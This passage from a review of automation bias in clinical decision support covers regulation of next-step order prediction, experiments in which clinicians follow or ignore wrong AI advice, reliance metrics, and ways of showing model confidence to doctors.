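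For software used in non-urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the product is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is unknown about the particular patient. TS4NAP could meet this recommendation fairly well by showing the doctor the past patients it found, the codes they share with the current patient, and the codes that are missing.

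The doctor could then review why the program predicted a stent, but not why a stent is advisable, because the program does not assess that. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, and most of its examples involve guidelines or approved drug labels. One hospital's past habits would be a weak substitute. The guidance does list machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so learning from data does not automatically disqualify a product.

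The rules may also encourage developers of next-step models to call their forecasts lists of options, since that might make it easier to avoid regulation. Cooley lists software that predicts a patient's response to a treatment among the FDA's examples of regulated devices, yet a doctor needs that kind of prediction to choose between a stent and bypass surgery. The boundary is not entirely consistent, since one of the FDA's examples of exempt software picks the class of allergy drug likely to work best for a patient.

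### Oversight in Europe and Utah

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible, rather than exempting software that a doctor can review. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. This category includes much of the software that informs treatment decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, especially when it provides information or recommendations for a human decision. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed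 postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The duty to let people interpret the output correctly is probably the most relevant to next-step lists, because a doctor who mistakes a forecast of what doctors will do for medical advice has misinterpreted it. A developer can more easily meet the duty to make users aware of automation bias, at least formally, by putting a warning in the manual, but a doctor can read the warning and still sign the prepared order at three in the morning. An override button also doesn't help much if the doctor has to fill in a form to use it.

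A draft law in Utah puts more weight on what the clinician does. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text, which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. An "assistive" system may suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A "directive" system acts under a protocol approved in advance, and a provider checks the action only afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system makes diagnoses and treatment decisions that nobody meaningfully reviews.

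Utah's draft uses "directive" more narrowly than usual, to cover only software that acts first. A suggestion that doctors merely feel obliged to follow would count as assistive. The draft's definition of meaningful review comes closer to addressing this problem, because it requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. A doctor who approves ten prepared orders with one click has made an affirmative decision, but it is hard to argue that he has evaluated each order for that patient.

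Regulators would still find such a rule difficult to enforce, because the record shows only that the doctor signed and when. A signature two seconds after the order appeared suggests little or no review, but a doctor who signed after two minutes may have been thinking carefully or taking an unrelated phone call. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* says that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as software becomes more autonomous. A hospital can better assess whether its doctors review suggestions by including some it knows to be wrong in a simulation, where no patient can be harmed, and counting how many the doctors sign.

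## What clinicians do when the suggestion is wrong

In many simulations, researchers have shown clinicians some wrong advice and counted how often it changed their decisions, though mostly with scans and diagnoses rather than orders. Clinicians follow wrong advice often enough to matter, and in one experiment inexperienced doctors followed it most of the time. Clinicians also ignore good advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

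### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, a distinction that *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces to research that began in aviation. A doctor makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by placing an unnecessary stent because it was first on the list, and an error of omission by missing something because the software didn't mention it.

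Suppose the man with the heart attack develops a loud new murmur, which could mean that a heart valve no longer closes. He needs an urgent ultrasound of the heart. But few past patients with his codes had that test at this point, so it isn't among the five suggestions. His doctor carefully weighs a stent against bypass surgery and never thinks of the ultrasound.

Ranked lists encourage this error because they rarely look empty. When no drug alert appears, a careful doctor may remember that this proves little. But a list of five sensible procedures looks complete, and nothing on the screen shows that a sixth is missing. In the test of ClinicNet by Wang and colleagues, a doctor who ordered only from the list would have left out more than half of the orders that doctors placed.

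### Anchoring, deference and underreliance

A doctor who follows wrong advice is not necessarily showing automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, whatever its source, so a colleague's guess can anchor a doctor too. When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

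If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the software gives 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is independent of the first estimate, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. They treat anchoring on a system's output as one facet of automation bias.

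The formula doesn't work for a next-step list because a doctor either places a stent or doesn't. The first item can still anchor her, for example by leading her to ask only whether there is a reason *not* to place a stent.

Following advice can also be reasonable. If a program is right about some question 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, the doctor may do well to follow it when she has no other evidence, although it will sometimes mislead her. She shows automation bias if she fails to use evidence against the advice that she has or could easily get. A next-step list can predict orders accurately without being a better guide than the doctor to what should be done.

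Underreliance is the opposite of overreliance: a doctor rejects correct advice and keeps a wrong judgment. Some of it comes from a general distrust of automated advice, which researchers call algorithmic aversion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

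### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To measure this ability, researchers ask people to make a decision, show them the advice, and ask them to decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. In words, they are:

- relative AI reliance = own errors corrected after right advice ÷ all own errors that met right advice
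- relative self-reliance = own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all own right answers that met wrong advice

Both are 100% for someone who always takes correct advice and never gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. In an invented example with 100 patients, 80 of the suggestions are correct.

| First decision | Suggestion | Patients | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
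| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 19 |

The doctors are right for 70 patients on their own and for 81 after seeing the suggestions. Their relative AI reliance is 18 out of 24, or 75%, and their relative self-reliance is 7 out of 14, or 50%. Seven patients end up with a wrong decision when the doctors would have been right without the software, and reporting only the rise from 70 to 81 would hide this.

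Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether doctors are using their own judgment. If they had followed every suggestion, they would have been right for 80 patients, almost as many as they actually were, but their relative self-reliance would have been zero. If they had always recognised which suggestions were right, they would have been right for 94.

Counting how often people switch to the software's answer is no better. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user ends up agreeing with the system. In the table, doctors switch in 25 of 38 disagreements (66%), assuming the doctor and the software gave the same wrong answer in the six cases where both were wrong. Those 25 switches combine 18 corrections with 7 harmful reversals.

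The two measures exclude the six patients in the last row of the table, whose doctors were already wrong before they saw the suggestion. An older approach, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes alongside them, would count these cases as overreliance because the doctors accepted wrong advice. The suggestion did not replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it may still have done some harm if it reassured a doctor who was about to reconsider.

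### Wrong suggestions about images

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, includes a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

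These numbers are alarming, but both of the inexperienced group's figures come from readings with advice, so the 60-percentage-point gap between them doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice alone. Right suggestions probably raised the 80% figure, and wrong ones lowered the 20% figure. Separating the two effects requires knowing how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

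Experience seems to help, but it doesn't reliably protect clinicians from wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists still misread most of the mammograms shown with misleading suggestions, and the aneurysm result comes from three readers per group. Sánchez reports that erroneous advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Evidence on errors of omission is scarcer. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer. A missed cancer is the closest equivalent in radiology to a list of suggestions that omits the correct next step.

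#### A real model's mistakes

Rosbach and colleagues used a real model's mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the model's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half the images. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

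The model reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the 25% line that matters for the genetic test to agree with the model. Of those changes, 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 29 corrected an error.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. This rate is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the model was right and could not have misled anyone. Experts must therefore have abandoned more than 7% of their correct estimates when the model's advice was wrong.

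However, some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the model. An expert who estimates 24% today may well estimate 27% in two weeks. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. Those made under time pressure missed the true value by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without time pressure, but the groups were small and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the model when they had to hurry. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the model's estimate and 1 means adopting it. Experts with more years in the field relied on it less.

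### Wrong advice about treatment

Experiments on treatment are closer to showing clinicians a next-step list. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. When the output was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13 to 17 points and correct plans by 8 to 19.

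That rise in confidence is a problem for any safeguard that depends on doctors asking for help when they feel unsure, because a doctor reassured by a wrong list will not ask.

#### When outcomes contradict the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow bad advice eventually notice that patients aren't responding as predicted. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

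The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | Experiment 1: "high" patients | Experiment 1: "low" patients | Experiment 2: "high" patients | Experiment 2: "low" patients |
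|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the label seem accurate, which can also happen on a ward. They gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" patients. To discover that their choices had caused the difference, physicians would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated.

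That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for "high" patients, and they gave it a substantial rating for both groups even though it had no effect.

Vinas and colleagues admit that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was experimental, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the first few decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, in which the physicians judged what the drug did after 60 outcomes.

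It's also unclear how much the effect depended on the labels coming from AI. The same research group had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in a version that did not stress that the labels came from AI, so any confident label might have had this effect. The physicians were also recruited online and reported their own profession. In practice, a doctor would also have had the patient's history and test results.

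#### Advice on whether to order a scan

The study closest to testing next-step suggestions was about one decision, whether to order a CT scan of an injured child's head. The scan can reveal a dangerous bleed, but its radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. In *Decision effect of a deep-learning model to assist a head computed tomography*, Heo, Ha and colleagues (2022) gave 22 emergency physicians 24 simulated cases. The physicians decided whether to order a scan, saw a recommendation from a model that predicts bleeding, and decided again.

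In 201 of the 528 responses, the physicians' first decision differed from the model's recommendation, and they changed 94 of those decisions (47%) after seeing it. They were much more likely to add a scan than to cancel one. They added a scan in 40 of the 56 responses (71%) where the model recommended one they had not ordered, but cancelled a scan in only 54 of the 145 (37%) where it recommended against one they had ordered. Physicians with less than five years of experience made most of the cancellations.

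A missed bleed can kill a child, while an unnecessary scan does little harm, so the threshold for ordering a scan is low. That could explain what looks like a bias towards doing more.

The physicians' decisions improved. Unnecessary scans fell from 191 to 145, and scans ordered in the 88 cases with a bleed rose from 70 to 80. But Heo and colleagues had chosen cases in which the model's advice matched what had happened. The 47% therefore roughly measures how often physicians corrected their own errors, and the study can't show how often they would have kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. In practice they would see many false alarms, since only 2% of the patients the model flagged in one hospital's records had a bleed.

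Even this study did not test a next-step prediction in the strict sense. Its model estimated the chance of a bleed, which is a reason to order a scan, rather than the chance that a doctor would order one.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

In the head-scan study, physicians rejected more than half of the recommendations that contradicted their own judgment, although the advice was good. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger study of management decisions. The study used 100 cases from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do.

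In the randomized part of the study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases. They had conventional resources for two, a chat with the language model GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but still scored lower than the plans that many AI systems wrote alone. They often left out appropriate actions the assistant had suggested. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have improved and outscored the assistant's.

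Doctors may have had good reasons for some of these omissions. The scoring counted an action as missing if the plan didn't state it, and many of the missing items were advice to the patient or follow-up, which a busy generalist may take for granted. Some physicians hardly used the assistant, and those who chatted with it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case.

Accepting every recommendation would also be risky. In the benchmark, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, though doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who checks each recommendation on the screen can catch a dangerous drug, but not a cancer test that the system never mentioned.

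Sánchez describes a trial with an even wider gap between doctors and software. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a much older model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

#### Use of a tool during a shift

Doctors can't overrely on a tool they don't use. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision support system made of several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

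Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor opened the system by 28%. A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also get busier as a shift goes on, or the doctor may already have dealt with the cases that needed help. Doctors also seem to have chosen when to use the system, since they used it more for radiology consultations. Skipping it for a sprained ankle doesn't count as underreliance unless we know that the doctor was wrong about the patient and the system would have been right.

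Whether tired or rushed doctors rely more on a model may depend on whether they have to open the software themselves. The pathology experts relied on the model more when they were short of time, but its estimate was already on their screens, while the emergency doctors had to open the software first. A next-step list that appears automatically in the order screen is more like the pathology experiment, so time pressure may well make doctors follow it more.

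### Assistance often helps on average

Trials in real care have found substantial benefits. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, includes a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The review found mixed results overall, with a clear difference between tools built into the clinical workflow and tools that only sent passive alerts. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) reports that emergency department nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with an AI triage tool.

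*Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* reports a trial of software that would look much like a next-step list. General practitioners in Belgium chose the reason for a blood test, and the software suggested a list of tests that they could add to or delete from. They ordered more appropriately than doctors without the list, and diagnostic errors did not increase. However, the list came from clinical guidelines. The trial is good evidence that doctors can use a short list of suggested tests well when someone has checked its contents, but nobody checks a list learned from past orders.

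All of this is consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. In the invented table, accuracy rises by 11 points even though the decisions for seven patients change from right to wrong. Whether a hospital should accept that exchange depends on how serious the seven errors are. The 18 corrected decisions would easily outweigh seven unnecessary blood tests but might not outweigh seven unnecessary operations.

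### From experiments to wards

Average accuracy in an experiment depends heavily on the share of suggestions that are wrong. If the doctors in the table keep the same habits but half of the suggestions are wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to about 64%. If only 5% are wrong, it rises to about 90%. Researchers include many wrong suggestions because they need enough of them to study, as Dratsch and colleagues did with 12 out of 40. The average from such an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on a ward where the software is wrong less often.

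Relative self-reliance carries over better because it counts only the cases where the advice was wrong, but it can still change with the error rate. People who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, and Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make the remaining errors more likely to go unnoticed. With 5% of suggestions wrong, the doctors in the table would give up a right answer for about 2 patients in 100. If they had also grown less watchful and kept only a fifth of their right answers against wrong advice, they would do so for about 3 in 100.

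The mix of patients can also distort behaviour. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study this with a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. A radiologist who finds cancer that often may start to expect it, and may then more readily believe a false alarm.

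Inventing the advice lets researchers control exactly when it is wrong, but the errors may be unlike those of real software. A random wrong category can be implausible enough for an expert to spot. A next-step model suggests what doctors usually do, so its errors will often be plausible and could be harder to catch than the errors in most of these experiments.

Written cases leave out much of what protects patients. On a ward, the doctor can examine the man with the heart attack, and a nurse or a surgeon may object to the stent. The doctor also knows that a mistake would hurt a real person, which a volunteer in an online study does not have to worry about. But wards also have interruptions, long shifts and pressure to clear beds, so doctors there may not resist bad advice any better.

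Few studies have tested ranked next-step lists directly. The OrderRex trial used the most similar display, but its researchers did not deliberately include bad suggestions. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a randomized trial of a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. Physicians had two minutes to read each of 16 written cases and name up to three diagnoses. A follow-up, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, reports how often their answers matched the list. A wrong diagnosis from such a list can still be corrected when the next test comes back, but a wrong next step may be an operation, which is harder to reverse.

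A direct test would give doctors the same cases with different lists. The right step would be first on some lists, fourth on others, and missing from the rest. A comparison group would see no list. Comparing the groups would show how much a bad first item misleads doctors, and how often they think of the right step when the list leaves it out.

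## Reporting confidence and withholding doubtful predictions

A next-step list would be much safer if doctors could tell which of its suggestions to doubt. Designers can help by showing how confident the model is in each prediction, or by hiding the predictions that are probably wrong. Either way, the doctor has to interpret the screen as the designer intended. The screen for the man with the heart attack could take any of these forms:

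| Display | What his doctor might see | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Stent next: 60%" | Know which event the 60% refers to, and have a threshold to compare it with |
| Word or colour | "Stent: likely", or a green bar | Know which probabilities the designer counts as likely |
| Rank | "1. Stent" | Remember that the first option may be barely ahead of the second, and may not be worth doing |
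| Set of candidates | "Stent, bypass surgery or pressure measurement" | Choose between them, and remember that the right step may be missing |
| Record on similar cases | "Correct forecast in 14 of 20 similar cases" | Judge whether those cases really resemble this one |
| No prediction | "No forecast for this patient" | Decide as if the software did not exist |

### What a confidence figure can add

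Suppose a program is right in 70 of 100 cases, and so is a doctor working alone. She gains nothing by following every suggestion. But suppose the program also reports 90% confidence in half of the cases and 50% in the other half, and both figures are calibrated, so it is right in 45 of the first 50 cases and 25 of the other 50. If the doctor is right 70% of the time in both groups, she can follow the program when it reports 90%, use her own judgment when it reports 50%, and be right in 45 + 35 = 80 cases.

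The ten extra correct decisions depend on whether the figures are calibrated and how she uses them. If the program displays 90% for every case, she will follow it every time and be right in 70. She will also be right in 70 if the figures are accurate but she follows the program regardless. Another problem is that a next-step model's percentage is the chance that doctors will take a step, not the chance that the step is right.

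Showing a probability alongside a prediction doesn't always improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved 24.6% of visual puzzles on their own and 53.5% to 60.5% with one of four kinds of AI support. People who saw the AI's answer with its probability did not do detectably better than those who saw only the answer. They recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, the highest rate of the four groups, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

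Clinicians may follow a prediction even when the confidence figure shown with it is low. In 2023, researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians to check 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without. Beside each AI diagnosis, the screen showed how often the model had been right when it gave similar outputs on a set of 2,273 earlier scans, and a colour bar marked uncertain cases. The researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on the AI when the figure was low. Overall, accuracy rose from 87% to 96% with the AI. But where the displayed figure was 25%, the clinicians did worse with the AI than without it. The AI had only two possible diagnoses, "torn" and "not torn", so when its diagnosis had a 25% chance of being right, the opposite one had a 75% chance. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

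#### When the percentage is wrong

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested how a badly wrong risk percentage affects decisions about what to do next. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with a percentage labelled "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short AI interpretation. The residents then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up and routine screening. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

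The residents chose the right management 84.0% of the time with reasonable estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the ten residents early in their training, whose accuracy was 77.3% with reasonable estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. For cancers, they chose correctly in 23 of 25 evaluations when the estimate was reasonable and 12 of 25 when it was wrong. The accuracy of the ten advanced residents hardly changed, at 90.7% with reasonable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

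The early-stage residents rated their confidence in the AI's estimate at a median of 4 out of 5 when it was reasonable and 3 when it was wrong. The advanced residents' median fell from 5 to 1. Both groups had doubts about the wrong estimate, but only the advanced residents were sure enough to disregard it.

No group worked without AI, so the fall from 77.3% to 45.3% combines the help from good estimates with the harm from bad ones. Each percentage also appeared beside a written interpretation, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Still, a reader who can't judge the case independently has no way to tell a wrong percentage from a right one.

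### Learning to correct a biased score

Doctors who use the same software every day might learn that its scores run high and adjust for this. If so, developers would have less need to perfect the calibration. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this on 200 online volunteers, not clinicians. In each of 50 trials, the volunteers watched an animation of coloured dots and saw an AI's guess about which colour was most common, along with its confidence. They then judged whether the guess was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

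The AI was right half of the time in all four groups, but its confidence figures differed between them. In the "reversed" group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher.

| Confidence figures | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

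People therefore learned to correct figures that were consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers describe the correction with a straight line in log-odds. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance a person gives the AI of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. When the display shows 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. In the group shown inflated figures, b fell on average from 0.62 to −1.9. These volunteers therefore took a displayed 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right at the start and about 13% at the end. Volunteers shown figures that were too low took it to mean about 64% at the start and 92% at the end.

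In the model, b changes after each answer by a learning rate times (g − v), where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a volunteer in the inflated group thinks the AI is 90% likely to be right (v = 0.9), and it is wrong. The average learning rate for wrong answers in that group was 0.46, so b falls by 0.46 × 0.9, or about 0.41, and a few confident mistakes are enough to make a person much more sceptical.

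The reversed figures were much harder to use. Of the people shown them, 44% were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People expect high confidence to mean high accuracy, and many could not abandon that expectation even though they saw the correct answer after every trial.

Doctors would find even the easier corrections difficult to learn on a ward. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning is likely to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. A doctor who places a stent never finds out how the same patient would have fared with bypass surgery. With a next-step list, the feedback she gets can mislead her, because the prediction comes true whenever she follows it. She could easily learn to trust the list more without learning whether its suggestions help patients. The confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's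 experiment were also unusually informative, since someone who used them perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. The experiment is therefore a poor reason for a hospital to leave bad confidence scores uncorrected.

### The model's record on similar cases

Another option is to show how often the model has been right in cases like the current one. A recent argument for using this display in medicine is based on an experiment that did not involve clinicians. For *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 American adults online and asked them to predict whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. All participants saw details such as age, education and working hours, and four of the five groups also saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time.

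To produce the record on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first one would be wrong. The tree sorts people by their characteristics into small groups, and the screen shows the share of each group for which the first model was right. In one example, the screen shows an accuracy of 80% overall and 82.5% for similar individuals. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the tree told them apart only 66% of the time.

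After ten practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's record on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so no one can use it to decide which predictions to reject. A participant who followed every prediction would have scored 80%, so the two better groups must have rejected some wrong ones.

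To test the effect of misleading figures, the experiment showed four of the eight wrong predictions with an appropriately low confidence or record, and the other four with a high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the model's confidence had about 0.6 times the odds of following a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but 2.8 times the odds when it was high. For the record on similar people, the odds ratios were about 0.55 and 1.9. Both displays therefore made people more selective, but also more vulnerable to wrong predictions with high figures. The record looks somewhat safer, but the difference was not significant.

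*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which shares most of its authors with the earlier paper, applies these results to physicians. Its abstract reports that stating overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", and that information about similar past cases helped, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

The results of Behzad and colleagues support this only in part. Showing the AI's plain confidence figure worked slightly better than showing its record on similar cases. The record beat the overall accuracy figure by only 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that either is better. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the record followed the AI more often than people who saw the prediction alone. The participants were also guessing incomes, which makes the results a weak basis for advice to doctors, who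 know more about their task and have much more to lose.

The idea still suits next-step lists fairly well, because TS4NAP already looks up similar patients. It could test its predictions on those patients and display the result, which would show a doctor that it does much worse on complicated sepsis than on knee replacements. But it might find only ten close matches. If its predictions were right for seven of them, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the display should show "7 of 10" instead of "70%". It should also say "matched what doctors did" instead of "correct", because a prediction can match what doctors did without being good advice.

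### Sets of candidates

A conformal prediction set gets longer as the model becomes less certain, so its length is a confidence signal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared such sets with fixed-length lists in three tasks outside medicine, including naming objects in photographs. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets in all three tasks, with medium-sized effects. The conformal sets were shorter on average, so people had fewer wrong candidates to consider, and a long set indicated that the case was hard. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

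This is a good reason to doubt the design of TS4NAP, which offers up to five suggestions whether or not the patient's next step is obvious. But a list whose length varies with the model's confidence could also cause problems in a hospital. When the model is confident, the list may contain a single procedure, which a doctor can easily read as an instruction. The list also doesn't show which procedures are more likely, so bypass surgery with a probability of 70% and a balloon pump with 16% would appear the same way.

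There is little evidence on how clinicians use conformal prediction. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers that applied the method to clinical problems, and most of the research had no input from practising clinicians. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) found no clear account of how prediction sets affect people's decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

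More recent medical work has the same gap. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes software that outlines structures on medical scans and marks where each outline is doubtful. The researchers offer these markings partly as a remedy for automation bias, since a clinician can look first at the doubtful edges. This is plausible, but they haven't validated the method in clinical practice. A next-step list has no equivalent of a doubtful edge, because a doctor has to accept or reject an operation as a whole.

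### Ranks in place of probabilities

If a model's probabilities are unreliable, its developers can choose not to display them. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant of the same name that leaves them out. The assistant, built for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, is a small language model that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. In the Ugandan district where its developers work, one clinical officer may see 80 to 120 patients a day.

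Aletheia had an expected calibration error of 0.275, and its probabilities were least well calibrated for critical conditions. Walusimbi and colleagues argue that clinicians will read a number printed beside a diagnosis as a probability. So the screen lists the diagnoses in order, each with a proportional bar and a severity label instead of a number.

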